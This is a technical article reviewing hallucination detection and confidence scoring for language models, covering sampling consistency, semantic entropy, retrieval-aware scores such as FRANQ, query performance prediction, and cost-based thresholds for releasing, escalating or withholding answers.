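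In the best-performing version, a language model compares each sentence of the original answer with each of N new answers and outputs whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 3 of 20 new answers support "The feeder entered service in 1987" and 17 don't, the sentence scores 0.85. A second version needs less compute. It uses an NLI model and averages the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence. The version that needs the least compute only counts words, and scores a sentence by its rarest word across the samples.

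Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. Scoring sentences at random would give 73.0 for finding false sentences and 27.0 for finding accurate ones.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
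|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, maximum | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Token probabilities from another model, average | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Agreement between samples detected hallucinations better than GPT-3's own probabilities did. Using probabilities from another model (LLaMA, with 30 billion parameters) worked poorly, probably because each model phrases text differently.

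The team then replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation between the detector's passage scores and the human scores rose from 78 to 86, so one paragraph of good evidence helped more than twenty further answers. GPT-3 is out of date, but later detectors still build on the method. *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, extends the word-counting version by counting near-synonyms together.

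### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log p, and the entropy is the average surprise. A model can express one fact in many ways, so the entropy of its exact wordings would be misleadingly high. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the entropy of the meanings.

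The probability that a model answers question x with the token sequence s is the product of its token probabilities. Many sequences share a meaning c, so the probability of that meaning is their sum:

P(c|x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s|x)

The semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

H(x) = −Σ_c P(c|x) · log P(c|x)

Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate H from samples. They draw ten answers at a temperature of 1 and sort them into clusters. An answer joins a cluster if, given the question, it and the cluster's first member entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Entailment has to hold in both directions because "It carries 150 MW and runs to the harbour" entails "It carries 150 MW", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first.

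The standard estimator weights each cluster by the token probabilities of its answers, averaged over each answer's length so that long answers don't look less certain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this averaging has little theoretical justification. Their discrete version instead uses the share of answers in each cluster as p, and performs about as well.

Suppose ten answers about the feeder fall into three clusters: seven give 150 MW, two give 120 MW and one gives 200 MW. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat,

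H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Ten different answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers were 150 MW, the entropy would be −1 · ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, even though the feeder's real limit is 78 MW.

Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from one. The example scores 0.65, which is not the probability that an answer is right, and all ten answers are wrong. The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so answers of 150 MW and 200 MW get the same score.

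Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. They left out the background passages that come with some sets because the models made too few errors with them to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, the entropy of exact wordings 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations 0.687. Semantic entropy's score is within the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found typical, so it still leaves many errors among the confident answers.

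Long answers need extra steps because two biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. For each of 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version that sorts 25 fresh answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy is therefore zero whether all 25 answers entail the claim or all 25 contradict it.

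Clustering can also fail. Llama 2 sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate clusters and raised a false alarm.

Results on other benchmarks vary. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) still describes methods that sample several answers as the state of the art on several benchmarks. On the test set built for *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines 31 features, semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for BEACON's best run. The same team built both the test set and BEACON, so the size of that gap needs independent confirmation. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that detector rankings changed between datasets. They recommend a weighted average of several scores, with weights tuned on graded answers from the intended use.

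### Cheaper estimates

Generating ten extra answers to every question is too expensive for many products. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) predict the semantic entropy from a single answer. They use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer). To train it, they run a question through the model and store a hidden state from near the end of its answer. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy, and label it "high" or "low". The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict this label from the hidden state, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe works without the extra samples.

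Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with similar ones trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two did about equally well on questions like those in training, but on a kind of question that neither was trained on, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. Probes also worked, though slightly less well, on the hidden state just before the answer begins, so a system could decline a question before writing anything.

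An entropy probe misses the same errors as the labels it is trained on. A question that drew ten identical wrong answers is labeled low-entropy in the training data.

Ciosek and colleagues also sample answers, but they use a Bayesian estimator to extract more information from each one. If the model's true probabilities are the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the feeder example, two sampled answers will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), and the discrete estimator will then give an entropy of zero. The Bayesian estimator treats two matching answers as weak evidence of low entropy. It starts with a prior over the probabilities of the meanings, updates it with each answer, and gives the expected entropy under the updated distribution. In the simplest version, with three possible meanings and a uniform prior, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47.

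The full method also uses a small set of training questions to estimate how many meanings are possible. It uses token probabilities because a meaning must be at least as probable as the sentences already seen that express it. It keeps sampling answers until its estimate is precise enough, so it samples more for hard questions than for easy ones.

In their tests of April 2025, the estimator needed 41% fewer samples on average than the original method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was largest when samples were scarce. For Llama 2 on trivia, its AUROC was 0.74 with two samples and 0.76 with five, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for the discrete estimator. On Mistral, it needed at least three samples to beat the methods that don't use entropy. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) cites a newer estimator for small samples called SENECA.

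### Three questions about nuclear plants

Engineers without access to any of this can still repeat a question by hand. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the nuclear industry. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory put three questions, each in three wordings, to the laboratory's assistant AiVA, which is built on OpenAI's technology. They compared the replies by eye and by cosine similarity, which here measures how far two texts use the same words.

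They first asked about the function of trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. The three replies agreed, with similarities of 85% to 88%, and AiVA gave a correct answer, which it labelled "highly confident".

When asked for the Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, of the alloy Inconel 690, AiVA gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. The replies with 211 and 208 were 95% similar because only the number differed. The reply with 207 was 63% to 65% similar to the others because it added a sentence of advice. Word overlap is therefore a poor test for numerical answers.

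Semantic entropy would also need care here, because it depends on how strictly the answers are clustered. Strict clustering would count the three figures as separate meanings and give an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three answers. An engineer would probably treat the figures as one, which would make the entropy zero. The real problem is that the answer depends on temperature, and neither result shows this. The modulus falls to 125.5 GPa at 2,000 °F, which none of the replies mentioned. AiVA named temperature as the most important factor only when asked what mattered most.

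The last question was how stress affects the time operators need for actions in the control room. Every reply was that stress slows them down. A specialist noted that some kinds of acute stress speed operators up but lead to more errors. None of AiVA's replies included this, so repeating the question did not reveal an omission that matters for safety.

Three questions are too few to show how often the technique works. Lybeck and colleagues also asked all the versions within one conversation, so earlier replies may have influenced later ones and made agreement more likely. They present the technique as supporting information and warn that a model "can be confidently wrong".

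### From consistency to correctness

Token probabilities, sampled answers and entropy probes all measure or estimate the spread of the model's answers to a prompt. Stated confidence is also an output of the model. *Reliability Scales Inversely* formally treats semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone. When the removal of the nearby line made the 150 MW answer false, the model's output distribution did not change, so its entropy stayed the same.

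People nevertheless often read agreement as a sign of truth. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article on medical use, describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree, and semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate. A gate lets answers through, which requires an argument like this one:

1. If an answer is wrong, repeated samples will disagree.
2. These samples agree.
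3. So the answer is right.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. The premise is easily confused with a more plausible claim, that samples tend to agree when a model has learned the right answer, but this doesn't rule out agreement on wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues list causes of such agreement, including training data that repeats a misconception and systematic failures of reasoning. Post-training can also make a model's answers less varied. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the answers of models tuned to follow instructions may vary little even when the models are uncertain. A model with the old manual in its prompt can also copy 150 MW from it every time.

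*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all fifteen further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors and 0.88 on other errors.

None of this refutes Farquhar and colleagues, who set out to detect only confabulations. These are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. Sampling several answers exposes confabulations, even on new questions and without labelled examples. A chatbot asked for the feeder's limit without the manual would probably also invent a figure, and that figure would vary between samples.

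The share of errors that semantic entropy catches in practice depends on how many are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that arbitrary errors are a principal category, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could have learned to detect other kinds. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have performed worse because it was simple and had only 400 training questions per dataset.

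Agreement can still raise the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 60% of a utility's questions correctly, and its samples all agree on 90% of those questions. If they also all agree on 20% of the questions it gets wrong, an answer with full agreement is right 87% of the time. If they all agree on 60% of the questions it gets wrong, that drops to 69%. The agreeing samples look the same in both cases, so the utility has to check a batch of answers against outside information to find out which applies.

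Huang and colleagues at the bank Capital One trained a classifier on a model's activations, using answers that experts had graded. The classifier reached a precision of 0.95 at a threshold that let 70.1% of answers through. The data are private, so outsiders can't verify the result. The experts also required each answer to be based on the retrieved articles, and Huang and colleagues assumed that these were the right articles.

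## Confidence scores that account for retrieval

Capital One's team assumed that its search component had found the right articles. A retrieval-aware confidence score doesn't require this assumption, because it depends on both the quality of the evidence and how the answer uses it. Ordinary scores are a poor substitute because a passage in the prompt often raises a model's confidence whether or not the passage is useful.

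### How passages change a model's certainty

*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which nine models answered multiple-choice medical questions from the PubMedQA and MedMCQA datasets. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its preferred option. Each model answered without documents, with an explanation of the correct answer, and with three documents from unrelated questions. The table shows average confidence for three models on MedMCQA, which has four options per question, with the documents placed before the question.

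| Model | Answers | No document | Explanation | Three irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | right | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| | wrong | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Phi-3.5 | right | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| | wrong | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | right | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | wrong | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence and that Phi-3.5 is among the models that can tell whether a document is relevant. The figures for Phi-3.5 don't support this well. Its confidence was a little lower with irrelevant documents than with the explanation, but far higher than with no document at all, even when its answer was wrong. Llama 2 came closer to the desired behavior, and Llama 3.1 hardly responded to the documents' content.

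Later studies used free-text answers and found that unhelpful passages often increase certainty. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven uncertainty measures on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. On the factual questions of the PopQA dataset, every measure fell on average when the prompt included a document, even an irrelevant one. Mistral's semantic entropy fell from 5.66 to 3.26 with the correct document and to 3.73 with an irrelevant one, so the irrelevant document lowered it about 80% as much as the correct one. (Their estimator has a different scale from the one in the feeder example.) The sum of eigenvalues, which roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers, fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either document.

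The confidence that models state can also differ widely from their accuracy. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer from three retrieved passages and give their confidence as a percentage. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was above 0.4 for every model. It ranged from about 0.22 on StrategyQA to 0.65 on Bamboogle.

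To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a correct passage and added two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the added passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, average confidence rose. When they supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, even though the passages now contradicted each other. A user who saw only the percentage would not have known about the conflict.

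Models also abstain less when they have documents. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer. But all the models tested also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain enough information to answer the question.

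### Five axioms

Soudani and colleagues set out five requirements, which they call axioms, for how an uncertainty measure should respond to retrieval. They assume that the retrieved passages are correct and don't contradict one another. Let r₁ be the model's answer to a question without the passages, r₂ its answer with them, and U the uncertainty of an answer. The axioms depend on whether the answer changes and how the passages relate to it.

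| Axiom | Answer | Passages | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | unchanged | support it | U(r₂) < U(r₁) | met |
| 2. Negatively consistent | unchanged | contradict it | U(r₂) > U(r₁) | largely unmet |
| 3. Positively changed | changed | support r₂, contradict r₁ | U(r₂) < U(r₁) | met |
| 4. Negatively changed | changed | support r₁, contradict r₂ | U(r₂) > U(r₁) | largely unmet |
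| 5. Neutrally consistent | unchanged | do neither | U(r₂) ≈ U(r₁) | met in part |

Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the idea that a false answer should carry more uncertainty than a true one. If the passages are correct, an answer they support is true and an answer they contradict is false. Soudani and colleagues justify the other three by intuition. For example, a model that repeats its answer after reading a correct passage that contradicts it should at least become less sure.

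None of the seven measures satisfied all five axioms. These were semantic entropy, the entropy of exact wordings, versions of both that give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning, and three measures of similarity between sampled answers. On average, uncertainty fell under each of axioms 1 to 4, although axioms 2 and 4 require it to rise. With Llama 2 and a keyword search, for example, semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55 under axiom 2 and from 4.15 to 3.55 under axiom 4. The measures may therefore satisfy axioms 1 and 3 only because retrieval lowers uncertainty whether or not it should.

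A weakness of this test is that Soudani and colleagues counted passages as contradicting an answer whenever the answer was wrong, without checking what the passages contained. Some retrieved passages may have supported the wrong answer, which would make a fall in uncertainty understandable. However, semantic entropy also fell, from 4.83 to 3.69, when they supplied the correct document and Llama 2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A second version of the test, which used an NLI model to compare answers with passages, gave similar results.

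The test of axiom 5 paired questions with irrelevant documents. With Llama 2, every measure changed significantly on TriviaQA. With Mistral, all seven passed on PopQA but not on the other two sets. On PopQA, Llama 2's semantic entropy fell across all questions but rose slightly on those where its answer stayed the same, so the fall must have come from questions where an irrelevant document changed the answer.

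Soudani and colleagues then corrected the measures by multiplying the uncertainty of r₂ by a factor:

U_corrected = (k₄ − α) · U

α = k₁ · E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ · R(r₁) + k₃ · R(r₂)

Here E is the probability that r₁ entails r₂, and R is how well the passages support an answer. The best version used MiniCheck, the small fact-checker, to compute R and set k₁ to k₄ to 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the answer stays the same and has full support, α is 1 and the factor is 0.2. If the answer changes and neither version has any support, the factor is 1.2. The uncertainty can therefore change sixfold, mostly because of support, since agreement with the model's earlier answer has little effect.

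The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy with Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on one question set, from 0.73 to 0.80 on another and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. But on all three sets, uncertainty still failed to rise in at least half the cases covered by axiom 2.

The framework assumes that the retrieved passages are correct, so it doesn't cover an outdated manual. Suppose a model would have answered 78 MW from memory but switches to 150 MW after reading the old manual. Axiom 3 then requires the model's uncertainty to fall. If the manual fully supports 150 MW and doesn't support 78 MW at all, the correction factor is 0.3, which lowers the uncertainty further.

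### Relevance, sufficiency, support and reliability

The old manual does well on some measures of retrieval quality and badly on others, so it helps to keep four quantities apart.

| Quantity | What it describes | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | whether a passage is about the question's topic | a page about transformers |
| Sufficiency | whether the passages contain enough to answer the question | a page on the feeder's maintenance that doesn't give its capacity |
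| Support | whether a particular claim follows from the passages | an answer of 300 MW when the manual gives 150 |
| Reliability | whether the source tends to be right about such matters | a manual that predates the removal of the nearby line |

Search engines mostly rank passages by relevance, and the classifiers that compare an answer with its source measure support. Joren and colleagues defined a property that neither measures, called sufficiency. Passages are sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, and it may combine several passages. Checking sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it writes anything.

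By design, the definition counts passages as sufficient even if the answer they support is wrong. The old manual is relevant to the feeder question and sufficient to answer it with the wrong figure, 150 MW. It fails only on reliability. Checking sufficiency helps when the search returns both the old and the corrected manual with nothing to show which applies, because Joren and colleagues count inconclusive or contradictory passages as insufficient. A checker that passes a claim if any one document supports it would accept 150 MW.

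They tested whether a language model could judge if passages contained enough information to answer a question, using 115 questions whose passages people had already labelled as sufficient or not. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, was right 93% of the time. They then used it to label whole benchmarks and found that 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which require combining several facts, came with insufficient passages.

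Models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages, and sometimes the passages filled one gap and the model supplied the rest. It could also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Even with sufficient passages, models made errors, and usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained, so better retrieval alone won't remove these errors.

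Reliability is the hardest of the four to measure from text, since an outdated page reads much like a current one, so information about the document is more useful. *RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for nuclear engineers that records the origin of each passage and cites documents down to the page. An earlier version introduced version gating, which restricts retrieval to authoritative and up-to-date sources. In the feeder example, the gate would block the old manual once the utility had registered a corrected one. But if the utility removed the line without reissuing the manual, the old manual would still be the latest version and would pass.

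### Splitting the probability that a claim is true

Support and reliability fit together in a short formula. The evidence either supports a claim or doesn't, so a true claim is either true and supported or true and unsupported:

P(true) = P(true and supported) + P(true and unsupported)

The probability that a claim is both supported and true equals the probability that it is supported times the probability that a supported claim is true. The same holds for unsupported claims, which gives

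P(true) = P(supported) · P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) · P(true | unsupported)

Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.9 that the manual supports the assistant's figure for a feeder. Supported figures are right 95% of the time if the manual is current, but only 50% if it is outdated, since some of its entries are still correct. Unsupported figures are right 30% of the time.

| Manual | Calculation | P(true) |
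|---|---|---|
| current | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.885 |
| outdated | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.48 |

The detector outputs 0.9 in both rows, so the difference in P(true) comes entirely from the source. A perfect detector wouldn't help much with the outdated manual, because even certain support would raise P(true) only to 0.5. Support can even make a claim less likely to be true. If engineers know that removing the line changed nearly every limit in one chapter, supported figures from that chapter may be right only 5% of the time. P(true) is then 0.075, well below the 0.3 for an unsupported guess.

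The formula is exact, but its result depends on the claims used to estimate its terms. If 90% of the supported figures in the utility's records came from current manuals and 10% from outdated ones, the pooled estimate of P(true | supported) is 0.905. Every answer with the same detector output then scores about 0.84. This score is right on average and could pass a calibration test, but it is slightly too low for answers drawn from current manuals and far too high for those drawn from outdated ones.

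### FRANQ

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRANQ, a detector built on this formula. FRANQ estimates P(supported) with AlignScore, a small classifier that works much like the entailment models described earlier. It estimates the other two terms from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

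An unsupported claim presumably came from the model's memory, so for long answers FRANQ measures how likely the model is to produce the claim without the retrieved passages. It removes the passages from the prompt, runs the same words through the model again and multiplies the probabilities of the claim's tokens. For supported claims in long answers, it uses the token probabilities with the passages included. Short answers take little compute to sample repeatedly, so FRANQ scores them with semantic entropy if they are supported and the sum of eigenvalues if they are not.

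FRANQ converts these raw scores into probabilities that the claims are true. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to claims already labelled true or false. The main version fits one function to supported claims and another to unsupported ones, because the same raw score can correspond to a different probability of truth in each group.

The estimate of P(true | supported) therefore depends on the model's certainty and on how often similar claims were true in the labelled data, but not on the particular source. If a model copies 150 MW from the old manual every time, its answers have a semantic entropy of zero, so FRANQ would give the answer the success rate of the most consistent supported answers in its labelled data. That rate would be high if the data came mostly from sound documents.

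Fadeeva and colleagues tested short answers to four sets of factual questions, using 200 labelled questions from each set for training and 1,000 for testing. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false answers.

| Model | FRANQ | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Falcon, 3B | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Gemma, 12B | 0.496 | 0.474 |

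The gains are small, and the first is well within the reported margin of error of about 0.008. The labels used for calibration mattered more. Without calibration, FRANQ scored 0.553 on the smaller Llama model, below plain semantic entropy at 0.613.

For long answers, the team collected replies to 76 questions, split them into claims and labelled whether each claim was supported and whether it was true. The main version of FRANQ was the best method for two of the four models. With Llama 8B, it scored 0.081, compared with 0.102 for the highest token entropy in the claim. All the scores are low because false claims were rare. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims first, and people rechecked only those it had marked false or unverifiable. After this check, the labels for the Llama 3B answers were 91% accurate, which is a weak basis for judging how well a detector finds rare errors.

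The most relevant test for the feeder used corrupted evidence. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a wrong date or place, so that a model could copy its source faithfully and still be wrong. AlignScore alone scored 0.659, semantic entropy 0.780 and FRANQ 0.813. Fadeeva and colleagues found that, in this test, the best estimate of whether a supported claim was true was the probability the model gave it without the passages. If a passage gives the wrong year for a well-known event, that probability can be low because the model has learned the right year. This would hardly help with one feeder's rating in one utility's manual, which the model has probably never learned.

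### Scoring retrieval before an answer exists

FRANQ needs a finished answer. Query performance prediction, a technique from research on search engines, estimates whether a search has succeeded before the model writes anything. Most modern search components turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score how closely they match. The scores of the top k results, s₁ to s_k, often indicate whether the search found something specific. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, describes several older predictors that use only these scores, among them:

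NQC = (1/s_C) · √[(1/k) · Σ (s_i − μ)²]

WIG = (μ − s_C) / √|q|

Here μ is the mean of the top scores, s_C is a baseline for the whole collection, and |q| is the number of words in the question. NQC (normalized query commitment) measures how widely the scores spread, and WIG (weighted information gain) measures how far they exceed the baseline.

Suppose a nine-word question about the feeder returns five passages with scores of 0.82, 0.61, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, and the baseline is 0.30. The first passage scores well above the others, and the results give an NQC of 0.31 and a WIG of 0.11. A question that the manuals don't cover might return scores of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.39, which give an NQC of about 0.02 and a WIG of 0.03.

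Veselý, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, developed a predictor for the Czech nuclear regulator. Part of the regulator's collection is classified, so it can't send questions to an outside company's model. It also has modest computers and must be able to reproduce every decision later. A predictor that takes a list of scores as input suits these constraints because it runs locally in milliseconds and its inputs are easy to log. Depending on the result, the system can answer, abstain or pass the question to a person.

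The predictor, GeneralQPP, uses 24 features of the question and the retrieval scores. On 14,514 questions from eight other domains, it reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.835 for the older predictors and 0.649 for a local language model that read the retrieved pages. Veselý also tested a hybrid of GeneralQPP and the language model on 1,510 synthetic questions about five Czech nuclear decrees, where it reached 0.931.

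The target in these tests was Hit@10, meaning that at least one relevant page appears among the top ten results. This is weaker than sufficiency, since a question may need two pages. Veselý assumes that the model will answer faithfully when it has good material, but Joren and colleagues found that models often don't. Synthetic questions may also be easier to match with the decrees than inspectors' real questions. Because an outdated manual has almost the same wording as a current one, the two would get almost the same retrieval scores.

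### Hand-set and learned weights

A system that combines several of these signals needs a weight for each. The simplest method is for its designers to choose the weights. *CAR-RAG* (Petrova, Koriakov and State) does this in an assistant that answers questions about car repair, although it weights two kinds of search rather than confidence signals. The first search looks for passages similar to the question, and the second first adds causal words such as "why" and "reason" to the question. A language model sorts each question into a category, which determines the weights. The first search gets 0.8 for factual questions, 0.2 for causal ones and 0.5 for diagnosing faults, and the second gets the remainder.

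They tested the system on 706 questions from a repair forum and compared each claim in its answers with the forum's accepted answer.

| Method | Contradicted claims | Unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.7% | 53.6% |
| Similarity search | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Graph-based search | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| CAR-RAG | 6.4% | 19.8% |

Petrova and colleagues call the contradicted claims "confidently incorrect", but they did not measure confidence, so the fall from 8.4% to 6.4% shows only that fewer claims disagreed with the forum. Unverifiable claims became more common. In their risk-weighted score, each supported claim adds 1 point, each contradicted claim loses 2.5 and each unverifiable claim loses 1. Applied to the overall percentages in the table, this gives similarity search 43.4 points per 100 claims and CAR-RAG 38.0. CAR-RAG scores higher only if the penalty for a contradicted claim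 is more than 5.2 points. That might be reasonable for brakes, but it needs justification. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and checked the claims.

Hand-set weights need no labelled examples and are easy to inspect, but they may be poorly chosen. Learned weights can adapt to the evidence if a team has suitable data.

| Method | Signals | How the weights are set | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
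| CAR-RAG | two kinds of search | by hand | none for the weights |
| Soudani and colleagues | uncertainty, support, agreement between answers | search over four numbers | 300 questions with known answers from each dataset |
| Joren and colleagues | sufficiency, self-rated confidence | logistic regression | answers marked right or wrong |
| FRANQ | support, two uncertainty scores | fixed formula, learned calibration | about 120 labelled short answers or 300 claims |
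| GeneralQPP | 24 features of the question and scores | small neural network | questions with their relevant pages marked |

Joren and colleagues' combination of sufficiency and self-rated confidence helped most with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on the HotpotQA questions. When the system answered only the questions it was surest of, accuracy was over 10% higher than with self-rated confidence alone. With the same model on Musique, the regression gave sufficiency a weight of zero, so it added nothing. A utility would have to refit the weights for its own model and questions.

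Learning more of the scoring rule from data doesn't always help when labels are scarce. Fadeeva and colleagues gave FRANQ's three signals to XGBoost, which learns its own rule for combining them as a set of decision trees. On short answers from the smaller Llama model, XGBoost scored 0.526, compared with 0.631 for FRANQ. FRANQ's formula sets in advance how support interacts with the other signals, while XGBoost had to learn this from a few hundred examples.

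Other methods need access to the model itself. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) describes how ReDeEP, which reads the answering model's activations, combines its signals by regression. Its score rises with the model's reliance on stored knowledge and falls with its use of the passages. That makes sense for detecting unsupported claims, but a model that copies carefully from the old manual would get a reassuringly low score.

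Liu and colleagues instead trained the model on about 2,000 of its own responses, selected because they judged the passages properly before stating a confidence. This reduced calibration error by 10.9% on questions like those in training and 8.0% on others. Their rules include having the model fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. This may work for a general question, but a model with both feeder manuals in its prompt would do better to compare their dates.

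The signals in the table don't include a document's age or whether the network has changed since its publication. A utility could add both, but it would need labelled claims from outdated manuals to learn how they affect the chance that a claim is correct. If about half of such claims are correct, engineers would have to check about 96 of them against the present network to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If only one supported claim in ten comes from an outdated manual, a random sample would need about 960 supported claims to include that many, so it would take less work to identify the outdated manuals and check only claims from them.

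## Thresholds, abstention and statistical guarantees

A confidence score is useful in a control room only after the utility decides what its assistant should do at each value. The assistant can release an answer unchanged, flag it with a warning, withhold it, or escalate it to a person to check before the operator acts.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong. Releasing a wrong answer is a miss and costs C_miss. Withholding a right answer is a false alarm and costs C_alarm. If the other outcomes cost nothing, releasing costs p · C_miss on average and withholding costs (1 − p) · C_alarm, so withholding is cheaper when

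p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, which matches the 99% requirement given earlier for safety-critical answers.

Escalation adds a third loss, the reviewer's time. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1,000 units, a false alarm 20 and a review 5, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, releasing it has a lower expected loss than a review when 1,000p < 5, or p < 0.005. Withholding it has a lower expected loss than a review when 20(1 − p) < 5, or p > 0.75.

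| Probability that the answer is wrong | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| below 0.005 | release |
| 0.005 to 0.75 | escalate |
| above 0.75 | withhold |

Without a reviewer, the system would withhold every answer above about 0.02. Flagging costs less than a formal review, but it relies on the operator to check the answer. If operators check only half of the flagged answers, a wrong one still costs 500 units on average.

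### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from that. Sort N answers into bins by confidence, and let bin m contain n_m answers with an average confidence of conf_m, of which a share acc_m is correct. Then

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

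A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a group of dangerously overconfident answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims come from an outdated chapter and score 0.99 each, but only half are right, so the system releases 50 false claims as nearly certain. If every other score is perfectly calibrated, the ECE is still only 0.0049, about as low as HALT-RAG's best result.

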